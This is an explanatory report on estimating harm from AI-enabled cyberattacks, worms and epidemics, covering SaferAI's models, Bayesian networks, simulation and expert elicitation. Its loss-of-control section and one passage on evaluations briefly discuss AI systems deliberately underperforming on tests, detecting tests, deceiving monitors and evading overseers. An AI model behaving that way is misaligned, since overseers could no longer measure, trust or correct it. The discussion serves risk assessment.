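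The last column uses logarithms to give each factor's share of the increase in harm. The part of the extra $99.6 million that comes from the higher chance of success depends on the order in which the factors change. If the chance of success doubles first, it adds $30 million. If it doubles last, after the other factors have raised the harm to $64.8 million, it adds $64.8 million. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor's share is the same in any order. The share for the chance of success is ln 2 ÷ ln 4.32, or 47.4%. The cyber paper reaches the same formula through Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

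These shares show where AI helps attackers most, but defenders shouldn't automatically divide their spending in the same proportions. The factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the harm. If better backups could halve the damage per attack for less money than it takes to halve the chance of success, they would be the better investment, even though AI affects the chance of success far more.

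The cyber paper assumes throughout that attackers have full use of the model, on the grounds that determined criminals could get around the safeguards of the time. It suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If attackers had only a 25% chance of getting unrestricted access, the expected harm would be the $30 million baseline plus a quarter of the extra $99.6 million, or $54.9 million. This factor can account for release conditions, although a single percentage is a crude summary of everything a developer might do to control access.

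### Ranges instead of single numbers

A single figure for each factor hides how uncertain the experts are. Murray and colleagues therefore ask each expert for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the chance that the truth lies between the two. They then fit a distribution to the answers. For a quantity such as harm per success they use a PERT distribution, a hump-shaped curve that has fixed ends and can lean to one side. Its mean is

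(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If an expert's curve for harm per success runs from $50,000 to $950,000 and peaks at $200,000, the mean is $300,000, the figure in the table.

Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves by drawing from them at random. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get an expected harm. It repeats this thousands of times, and the results form a distribution that gives analysts an average or a range. Each run uses only one expert's curves to preserve the links between that person's estimates, since someone who thinks AI will greatly help criminals is likely to give high figures for several factors.

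Multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones is simpler but can give far too wide a range. Suppose the figures in the "With AI" column are medians, each as likely to be too low as too high. The 90% range runs from half the median to twice the median for each of the first three factors, and from a third to three times the median for harm per success. The high values multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 times the product of the medians, and the low values to 1/24 of it, so the range would be $5.4 million to $3.1 billion. But harm near the top of that range would require all four factors to be near their highest values at once. If the errors are independent and the distributions are lognormal (the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve), a simulation gives a 90% range of about $25 million to $660 million.

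Each draw averages over good and bad years, so the spread between draws reflects the experts' uncertainty but not the role of chance in any one year. Chance may matter little for common crimes. With 432 successful attacks expected in a year, the actual number would typically differ by about 5% if the attacks were independent. Chance matters a great deal for rare disasters, since a 3% probability of $4 billion in damage means that a given year brings either no damage or the full $4 billion.

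To find the chance that next year's damage will exceed a given amount, analysts would need a second simulation inside the first. For each set of factors, it would model many individual years and record the damage in each. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension but left it out to keep the method simple. Their simulation therefore doesn't yet produce the exceedance curve a regulator would want.

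### Why the median misleads

Suppose the distribution for yearly harm is lognormal with a median of $100 million, and its 90% range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, or $10 million to $1 billion. The mean is about $266 million, roughly 2.7 times the median. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × exp(*σ*² ÷ 2)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the harm. On a bell curve, the top of the 90% range is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Here it is also ln 10 above the middle, so *σ* = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.40, and exp(0.98) ≈ 2.66.

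The mean is higher than the median because harm above the median by a given factor raises the mean more than harm below it by the same factor lowers it. Harm ten times the median is $900 million above it, while harm one-tenth of the median is only $90 million below it. In this distribution, the worst 5% of possibilities account for about 40% of the mean.

Expected harm is a mean, so reporting the median instead will understate it. An insurer that based its premiums on the median would collect $100 million for an average loss of $266 million. Adding the medians of nine scenarios also usually understates their total expected harm, which is the sum of their means.

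The most likely value is an even worse guide. In this distribution it is about $14 million, a nineteenth of the mean. The cyber paper cites research showing that people who give a best guess tend to report the most likely value. Multiplying such guesses together would give neither the mean nor any other useful figure, so the modellers fit distributions first.

This kind of skew occurred in one ransomware scenario, where nine cybersecurity experts produced a distribution of total harm whose mean was above its 75th percentile. The true distribution may be even more skewed, because the modellers asked about the average damage from an attack, not how much damage varies between attacks, and because a PERT curve sets a fixed upper limit on losses. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates the risk when a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend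 modelling those attacks separately.

### Estimating the chance of crossing a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a risk threshold instead of an attack. It proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate how likely it is that AI has pushed cyber risk past that threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the chances of another. Some nodes would describe what a model can do and how easily criminals can get it, and others would describe defences, such as email filters. The final node would represent whether the threshold has been passed.

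A small invented network illustrates the calculation. Two variables affect whether extra damage in a year reaches the $100 million threshold: whether a new model gives attackers strong tools, and whether most companies have updated their defences.

| Attackers' tools | Companies' defences | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Old | 60% |
| Strong | Updated | 20% |
| Weak | Old | 10% |
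| Weak | Updated | 2% |

Before testing the model, analysts think there is a 40% chance that the tools will be strong and, separately, a 50% chance that defences will be old. Weighting each row by its probability gives a 19.6% chance of crossing the threshold. If tests then show that the tools are strong, the chance rises to 40%. If companies respond by updating their defences, it falls to 20%. The network also works in reverse. If the analysts learn only that damage has crossed the threshold, the chance that the tools were strong rises from 40% to 82%.

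New evidence can change the figures inside the network too. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations. If an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30%, and analysts decide that this opinion is worth 20 observed attempts, it counts as 6 successes out of 20. If they later observe 80 real attempts and 40 succeed, the new estimate is 46 out of 100, or 46%. The original opinion affects the estimate less as they collect more data.

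Including defences can greatly change the estimated harm. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing, a 4.5-fold difference. In the same study, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If every email had to pass a filter that good, fewer than 2% of the AI-written ones would lead to a click. But many companies would have no such filter, and attackers would rewrite their emails to get past it. A network can include a node for each of these possibilities, provided someone can estimate the probabilities.

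Jackson and colleagues do not calculate the chance of crossing any threshold. They collect evidence about phishing and sketch a network for it, but the network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email, which is far short of damage to a whole economy. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. SaferAI's modellers have attempted this by asking experts what each benchmark task implies.

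Both approaches use Bayesian networks, though SaferAI's are simple ones in which a few steps feed into a single product. SaferAI's modellers run Monte Carlo simulations by drawing from experts' distributions, so Jackson and colleagues' argument that the method usually needs plenty of historical data has little force against them. The main difference is that SaferAI models particular attacks closely and mostly takes defences as given, while the Berkeley network would cover attack and defence together but in less detail for any one attack.

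A harm estimate in dollars can be compared directly with the cost of a safeguard. The probability of crossing a threshold is more useful to a regulator who has already set one, but it depends on the threshold being clear. Jackson and colleagues use a sample threshold of a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they admit that it keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in company frameworks. They also suggest that the final node could have the states Low, Medium, High and Intolerable, in which case the network would keep the tiers and assign a probability to each.

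Size is also a constraint, because a node's table needs a row for every combination of the variables that feed into it. Two yes-or-no variables need four rows, as above, but ten need 1,024. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should expect to use several models. A model designed to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard would reduce it most.

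### Errors that move together

The simulation of the worked example treated errors in the four factors as unrelated, which gave a range of $25 million to $660 million. The errors are probably related, because a model that is better than expected at one part of an attack is likely to be better at other parts too. If the four errors moved together perfectly, the 90% range would be the full $5.4 million to $3.1 billion. The mean would also rise, from about $210 million to about $840 million, because high values would coincide and multiply. Treating related factors as independent can therefore make the mean too low and the range too narrow.

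SaferAI's models account for some of these connections. The probability of each step assumes success at the previous one, the same benchmark scores inform several factors, and each draw uses a single expert's estimates. But the models leave out other connections, such as the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success. Adding them all would take a great deal of work, because each pair of factors would need its own estimate, usually with very little evidence behind it. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Some participants in the workshop doubted that more complicated models would be more accurate. A modeller could reasonably keep the factors independent and then repeat the calculation with strong correlations to see how much the answer changes.

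The tests are another shared source of error. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, every factor in every scenario will be too low. Averaging over more scenarios would not correct this. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the result more than any other uncertainty in their risk model.

### Attackers and defenders who respond

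SaferAI's cyber models leave out defenders' responses to AI. The modellers justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. That may hold for a few months, but an estimate for a whole year leaves time for companies to react. In the small network above, an arrow from tools to defences could represent their reaction. If strong tools raised the chance of updated defences from 50% to 80%, the chance of crossing the threshold with strong tools would fall from 40% to 28%.

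Attackers would then react to the new defences, but an ordinary Bayesian network can't represent this feedback directly because its arrows can't form a loop. The same problem affects the link between profit and the number of attacks. If criminals' takings are proportional to the damage they do, AI makes the average attempt in the worked example 2.4 times as profitable, because attacks succeed twice as often and each success is worth 1.2 times as much. That should attract more criminals, whose success may attract others, until competition, arrests or better defences make the crime less rewarding.

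SaferAI instructed its experts to consider whether AI would draw in new attackers, so the rise from 100 to 120 groups might already include some of this effect. But the formula doesn't link the number of groups to their chance of success. If a new defence cut that chance back to 6%, the model would still have 120 groups making 30 attempts each, and it would predict exactly half the harm. The real benefit would be larger if some criminals gave up and smaller if they moved on to other victims. This seriously limits the model's usefulness for choosing between defences.

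Modellers can avoid the loop by making a copy of the network for each period, so that this year's profits affect next year's attackers. They can also simulate individual attackers and companies that respond to one another. Both methods need many more estimates. Keeping the model as a snapshot and revising it often takes less work, but people at the workshop worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

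### Scenarios that nobody modelled

Nine scenarios cannot cover all cybercrime, so even a perfect estimate for each would leave out some of the harm. Within each scenario, a network can include a "leak", a small probability that an attacker succeeds by a route the modellers didn't think of, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Their way of choosing scenarios also favours attacks that have happened before. They reply that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total over the next 12 months. This is plausible for everyday crime but less so over longer periods, and it gives little reassurance to anyone mainly worried about an unprecedented attack.

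For these reasons, several people at the workshop thought that existing methods mostly give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound is still useful when the modelled scenarios already add up to more risk than a regulator will accept, because including the missing ones can only strengthen the case for action. But a low total, like a low score on a capability test, cannot show that a model is safe.

Scenarios can also overlap, which can make the total too high. One of SaferAI's nine scenarios concerns criminals who steal login details and sell them. Most of the harm comes later, when buyers use the details in ransomware attacks. Ransomware has its own scenarios, so adding up all nine could count some attacks twice. The cyber paper suggests linking the models of such scenarios, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

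### Loss of control

Murray and colleagues think their method could extend to scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because these also involve an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. But each part of the formula is harder to estimate for these scenarios.

Nothing has happened on the scale that people fear, so the baseline is zero and experts have no past rate to adjust. They also have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK to provide an agreed list of steps. The number of attackers has no clear meaning either. A developer might run a million copies of the same model, but they can't be counted as a million separate attackers because they share the same weights. If one copy is inclined to evade its overseers, the rest probably are too. Safeguards might also fail together, since a system that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the next.

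The probabilities could be too small to measure. Suppose the copies carry out a billion tasks a year. If one task in a billion leads to an escape, there will be about one escape a year; if one in a hundred billion does, there will be about one a century. To rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about three billion runs without an escape. Even those would prove little if the model could detect tests and behaved differently during them. Unlike cybercrime estimates, which rely on benchmarks that criminals don't take, loss-of-control estimates depend on testing a system that might itself have a reason to fail.

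Writing out the steps that lead to harm could still be worthwhile, because it would show developers where a safeguard might prevent it. But a dollar figure for the expected harm would depend almost entirely on the experts' guesses.

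## What numbers have the first estimates produced?

In December 2025, SaferAI published estimates of the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimated the damage for attackers with no useful AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can solve the hardest tasks the modellers took from Cybench and BountyBench. The modellers call this last level "saturated", because a better AI could not get a higher score. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with late-2025 AI than with no useful AI.

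| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Tricks a small company into paying an invoice to the wrong account | Rises, more than in any other scenario |
| One to three criminals | Buy passwords, steal private data and threaten to publish it | Rises |
| One to three criminals | Steal login details with fake emails and sell them | Rises |
| Gang of about ten professionals | Floods a bank or retailer with traffic to knock it offline | Rises |
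| Gang of about ten professionals | Holds a smaller company's data to ransom | Rises |
| Gang of about ten professionals | Holds a large company's data to ransom | Falls |
| State hackers | Cut off power from a regional electricity company | Rises |
| State hackers | Cut off power from a major electricity company | Rises |
| The most capable state hackers | Steal weapons designs from a defence contractor | Falls |

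For eight of the nine scenarios, SaferAI took its estimates of AI's effect from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the roles of five invented security specialists. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect in the remaining scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. As a check, SaferAI had the model estimate that scenario too. The experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large.

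SaferAI describes the results as illustrative and warns against using them directly for decisions without further validation. It has more confidence in them for comparisons, such as judging which risks to tackle first.

### Why two scenarios got safer

The two decreases in the estimates are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer. The reason given in Claude's output was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. A clumsy tool could have that effect, but the best state hackers could stop using it, and Claude's output included roughly the same point.

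The other cause was statistical. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, and a narrower range lowers the mean of a skewed distribution. In the last section's example, the median was $100 million and the 90% range extended a factor of ten either way. Narrowing that to a factor of three would lower the mean, which is the expected harm, from $266 million to about $125 million without changing the median.

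The same effect lowered some factors in three other scenarios, but increases elsewhere outweighed it. The count of seven out of nine therefore depends partly on how wide a range the estimator gave, and some of the seven increases are probably too small.

### One scenario in dollars

In the scenario that the human experts also estimated, a gang exploits a flaw in the public-facing software of a company with $10 million to $50 million in revenue, then copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands payment.

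To estimate the number of gangs, SaferAI assumed that there were about 700 affiliates, meaning criminals who rent ransomware from a larger operation, and that 200 of them were gangs of about ten people. It assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those that do both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of that last group get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which SaferAI rounded to 10. Other plausible assumptions gave totals from 1 to 40.

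SaferAI estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, that each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and that a successful attack costs $815,000 on average, mostly for recovery. This gives a total cost of a little over $100 million a year. The table compares this baseline with Claude's estimates for the other two levels. It shows the most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | Saturated |
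|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5 million) |
| Total damage per year | About $100 million | $103 million ($8.8 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

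The figures in the bottom row aren't comparable, which makes late-2025 AI seem to have made almost no difference. The baseline is a product of most likely values, while the other two totals are the peaks of simulated distributions, which tend to be much lower. Multiplying the most likely values for all three levels gives about $100 million, $260 million and $590 million, so on this measure late-2025 AI made the damage about two and a half times as large. The chance of completing every step of the attack rises from 6.4% to about 11% and then 14%. The dollar figures from this method are poor estimates of expected damage, for the reasons in the last section, but they are calculated the same way for each level.

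The ratio is also more reliable than the dollar amounts. If there were really 20 gangs without AI instead of 10, and AI still increased their number by a fifth, every total would double but the ratios would stay the same.

### What drove the increases

No single factor explained the rise in all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence, even though automation should make attacks easier to repeat. Claude reasoned that more attempts require more infrastructure and bring a greater risk of arrest. Some of the human experts similarly said that ransomware gangs might not want the extra attention.

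The experts also doubted that AI would create many new gangs. Joining a ransomware group as an affiliate takes money and a reputation as well as skill. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download.

An attempt became more likely to succeed in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were espionage and the theft of private data with purchased passwords. But the number of attacks grew most in the data theft and invoice fraud scenarios. A company that tracked only the share of attacks that succeeded would miss this increase.

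For ransomware, the paired scenarios gave little sign that AI helps attackers move on to bigger targets. More gangs attacked smaller companies, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for power companies were mixed. AI drew more attackers towards the large ones, especially at the saturated level, but successful attacks increased more at the small ones.

The most practical result is an estimate of how AI changes which step of an attack is harder. In the human experts' ransomware estimates, attackers without AI found it harder to gain administrator rights on a machine than to move from one machine to the next. Late-2025 AI helped a lot with gaining administrator rights but very little with moving between machines, so movement became the harder step. If the experts are right, a company might benefit from dividing its network into sealed-off sections. Claude also considered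 this a barrier that better AI could not remove.

### How the uncertainty grew

In almost all of the models, the range of possible damage became wider in dollars as AI improved. For ransomware against smaller companies, Claude's 90% range was about $1.7 billion wide for late-2025 AI and $2.9 billion wide at the saturated level, but the ratio of the top of that range to the bottom fell from about 200 to about 100.

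The human experts' uncertainty grew in a more worrying way, with more and more weight on extreme losses as AI improved. This makes sense because they had seen late-2025 AI in use but could only imagine AI that solved everything. They disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the cost of an attack. Claude's estimates did not show the same growing weight on extreme losses, so the results for the eight scenarios without human estimates may understate the risk of a very bad outcome.

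SaferAI found that all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in the totals, so better data on any one of them would reduce that uncertainty only a little.

### When the benchmark runs out

To get a risk estimate from these models, an analyst first has to convert an AI system's test results into a single position on a difficulty scale. This was awkward even in 2025. SaferAI ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system it knew of, which used OpenAI's o3 model, had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then added the ranks from 1 upward for as long as the sum stayed below 113. It stopped at the 14th task, where the sum was 105. In the risk model, the system could therefore solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had actually solved only two of those 14 and three much harder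 ones.

By mid-2026, the best models could solve nearly all of Cybench's tasks, up from about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. The hardest Cybench task in SaferAI's models ranks 38th out of 42, and the experts gave no estimates for harder tasks. For any AI model that can solve those harder tasks, the estimate is only a minimum, and it relies on the answers the experts were least sure about.

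Losing Cybench affected only some of the estimates, because each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks. In the ransomware scenario, Cybench scores determine the estimates for moving through a network, encrypting data and extorting money. BountyBench scores determine the estimates for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the chance of breaking in. SaferAI found that the total risk was much more sensitive to BountyBench, so losing Cybench mattered less than losing BountyBench would.

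BountyBench, which SaferAI used to measure how well models discover flaws in source code, may not remain useful either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, found that the best models had already saturated every benchmark it identified for this ability.

One alternative is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an AI system has to carry out a whole attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate of cyber capability on a range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A range is closer to a real attack than a set of puzzles is, although Anterola and colleagues caution that it does not directly measure how often real attacks would succeed. But AI systems are nearing the top of this scale too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a newer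 version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's cyber ranges. One of them is a 32-step simulation called "The Last Ones", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

AISI also estimates time horizons, which measure an AI system's ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete. The institute limits how much text a model may produce during the test. Help Net Security reports that without this limit, success rates would be too high for a reliable estimate. But a criminal willing to pay for more computing could get more out of the same model than it achieved in the test.

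Another approach is to count real events. Epoch AI found a sharp rise in newly recorded software flaws across 21 notable organisations when Mythos Preview came out. Such a count has no maximum, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of risk. Many of the flaws came from companies that were using the model to secure their own software, so a high count could mean that attackers will soon have fewer flaws to exploit. SaferAI has been working on combining several sources of evidence, including cyber ranges, incident records and transcripts of what AI systems do during tests.

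New indicators also need new estimates. SaferAI spent eight weeks and $10,000 to get human estimates for a single scenario, so nine scenarios done one after another would take 72 weeks. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to figures that Help Net Security attributes to the research organisation METR. At that rate, task length would grow about fifteenfold during those 72 weeks.

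### Worms

None of the nine models covers computer worms, programs that spread from one machine to another by themselves. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates this risk both with a risk model based on past cases and with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters.

The risk model and the survey both cover a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write attack code as good as that of the elite. In the risk model, worms that destroy or damage data would plausibly do billions of dollars of extra damage a year. Survey respondents estimated the chance of at least one worm attack in 2026 causing $10 billion or more in damage, and their median estimate roughly tripled if the capability were widely available. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold,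 to tens of billions of dollars.

The effect appears larger in the survey than in the risk model. If the total rose fivefold to $20 billion, for instance, AI would account for $16 billion of it. Still, the two methods agree to within a factor of a few, which is good by the standards of this field.

The worm survey also included a question about exceedance probability, which SaferAI's simulations do not provide. This matters because a single $10 billion worm would do more than three times the damage at the top of SaferAI's range for ransomware against smaller companies, even at the saturated level.

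However, the survey's answers depend on people imagining that attackers had a certain capability. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, when respondents might not have expected that capability soon. To use the result, a government has to judge for itself whether attackers now have it.

### Epidemics

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so modellers have far less data. Anterola and colleagues applied the same kind of formula to biology and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support even a minimum quantitative threshold. The alternative is to ask people directly to estimate the probability of a disaster.

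*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated it again assuming that AI had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. They also estimated it with safeguards added, including protections on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

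The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column assumes that the yearly chance stays the same for a decade.

| Situation | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI abilities | 0.3% | 3% |
| With the AI abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| With the AI abilities and the safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts estimated that AI multiplies the risk by five and that the safeguards would remove more than 90% of the increase. The second estimate applies only to the full set of safeguards, so a government that adopted half of them could not assume it would get half the benefit.

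The forecasts of when AI would gain these abilities were poor. Participants generally expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests that the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

That error makes the 1.5% harder to interpret. It does not show that the figure is wrong, because predicting when an ability will arrive is different from predicting what people would do with it. But someone who thinks an ability is many years away may picture it in a world where AI has also advanced in many other ways, and some of the 1.5% could be due to those other advances. If the participants had known that a model they could use within months would pass the test, they might have given a lower figure, or a higher one because the world would have had less time to prepare.

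*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti and Halstead, 2025) estimates the risk of attacks by individuals acting alone. If AI gave one in ten science graduates the necessary skills, the yearly chance of such an attack causing an epidemic might rise from about 0.15% to 1%. The extra risk would average roughly 12,000 deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

The two biological estimates are closer than they look. AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk in the survey and 0.85 points in Righetti and Halstead's estimate, although the survey covered human-caused epidemics in general. The survey's figures imply at least 1,200 extra deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000), a tenth of Righetti and Halstead's 12,000. But the 1,200 assumes that every epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, while Righetti and Halstead's figures imply an average of about 1.4 million. The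 similar probabilities are mildly reassuring, but they aren't fully independent evidence, because both depend on expert judgement about events with almost no precedent.

### Decisions that the figures can settle

Even a very uncertain estimate can justify a safeguard. According to the median expert in the epidemic survey, the package of safeguards lowers the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points, which prevents at least 1,100 deaths a year on average. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, the package is worth at least $11 billion a year. A package costing $1 billion a year would therefore be worth buying even if the experts had overestimated its effect tenfold. The government could learn from a label such as "High" that it needed safeguards, but not how much to spend on them.

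The ransomware estimates can also settle some questions about limits. Claude's 90% range for late-2025 AI is $8.8 million to $1.7 billion a year. A regulator with a $5 million limit on damage from this kind of attack could conclude that the risk was too high. A regulator with a $100 million limit could not conclude anything, because the limit falls well inside the range. A regulator with a $5 billion limit might consider the risk acceptable, but that conclusion would be risky because the human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did.

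The figures are least informative about cybercrime as a whole. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, meant as a baseline for judging AI's contribution, mentions a 10% increase in cybercrime as a possible threshold for a company or government to set. Anterola and colleagues cite an early-2026 estimate of about $500 billion a year in total damage, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 10% increase could therefore mean $10 billion to $100 billion. Official reports would not resolve this uncertainty, since losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate.

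SaferAI's risk models can't help developers decide how widely to release an AI model, which is one of their main decisions, because all nine assume that attackers have unrestricted use of it.

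## How should probabilities be drawn from experts?

Someone has to judge how many ransomware gangs there would be if every gang had an AI system that could solve BountyBench's hardest tasks, because police records can show at most how many were active last year. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes expert judgement as suited to questions that an experiment could answer in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. Nobody needs an expert's opinion on the speed of light, because physicists can measure it, and experts can't help with the behaviour of a god, because nobody has expertise in it.

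A cyber risk model needs to estimate both how much AI helps with a given step of an attack and how many people would take up ransomware. Researchers could, in theory, measure AI's effect on a step by giving an AI system to half of a large group of hackers and comparing their success with that of the other half. The number of people who would take up ransomware is harder to estimate because it depends on what they choose to do, and Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

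### Common errors

People who know their field well can still be bad at estimating its uncertainties. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities from their own fields, such as the results of food safety tests. The analysts knew the true values or learned them later. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test, meaning that results as poor as theirs would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if their stated probabilities had been right.

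Experts are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. They also tend to anchor, which means that their estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues warn in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that experts can anchor even on irrelevant figures in their briefing notes.

Experts may also interpret the same question differently. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 AI experts, counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Other surveys use the word only for an event that kills a tenth of humanity. If a question asks only for the chance of an "AI catastrophe", one expert might answer 10% and another 0.1% even though they expect the same future.

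Choosing more eminent experts doesn't solve these problems. Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and publications are very poor guides to how well someone will estimate. Specialist knowledge may not help much either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about the near future.

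### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), which grew out of the Australian government's requests for better decisions about biosecurity. Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, although groups larger than 6 to 12 perform only slightly better.

In the first stage, the experts investigate each question alone and don't discuss it with one another. For a quantity, such as the number of gangs, they answer four questions:

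1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and set their lower and upper limits too close to it. Asking for the limits first makes them think about how the value could turn out to be very low or very high. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless answers, such as a range of 0 to 1 for a probability.

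The analyst then converts everyone's range to the same level of confidence. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest values, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the standard level, then

new lowest value = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S* ÷ *C*

new highest value = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S* ÷ *C*

Suppose an expert's best guess is 12 gangs, and they are 60% confident that the number is between 8 and 22. To reach 90% confidence, the analyst widens the range to between 6 and 27. Research that Hemming and colleagues cite found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level, which is a reason not to ask everyone for a 90% range.

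IDEA normally leaves out the fourth question when experts estimate the probability of a single event, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability. SaferAI kept the question for the steps of an attack. This is reasonable if experts treat the chance of success as a rate, such as the number of successes in 100 attempts.

The second stage is a discussion. Each expert sees a chart of everyone's estimates under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the true value especially high or low. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach agreement. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the results.

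In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After the experts discussed their estimates, three of them changed their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion made the average much more accurate, but the median was no higher than 0.5 even before it.

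### Combining the answers

IDEA combines experts' estimates mathematically, usually by averaging the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. A group could instead argue until it agrees, but its most forceful members may then have too much influence.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is easy to explain but can produce false confidence. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps with neither. Mixing the two probability distributions with equal weight instead gives a range of about 0 to 11. SaferAI does this by picking one expert at random for each run of its simulation.

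Mixing experts' distributions can also give a better single estimate than averaging their medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of the mixed distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Across 570 such estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from mixing distributions with equal weights.

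SaferAI's approach has a different weakness. IDEA doesn't specify whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a most likely value, and SaferAI treats it as the most likely value when fitting a distribution. If an expert meant the median of a skewed distribution, the fitted curve will be wrong. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts to explain such assumptions to experts before they answer.

### Weighting experts by their record

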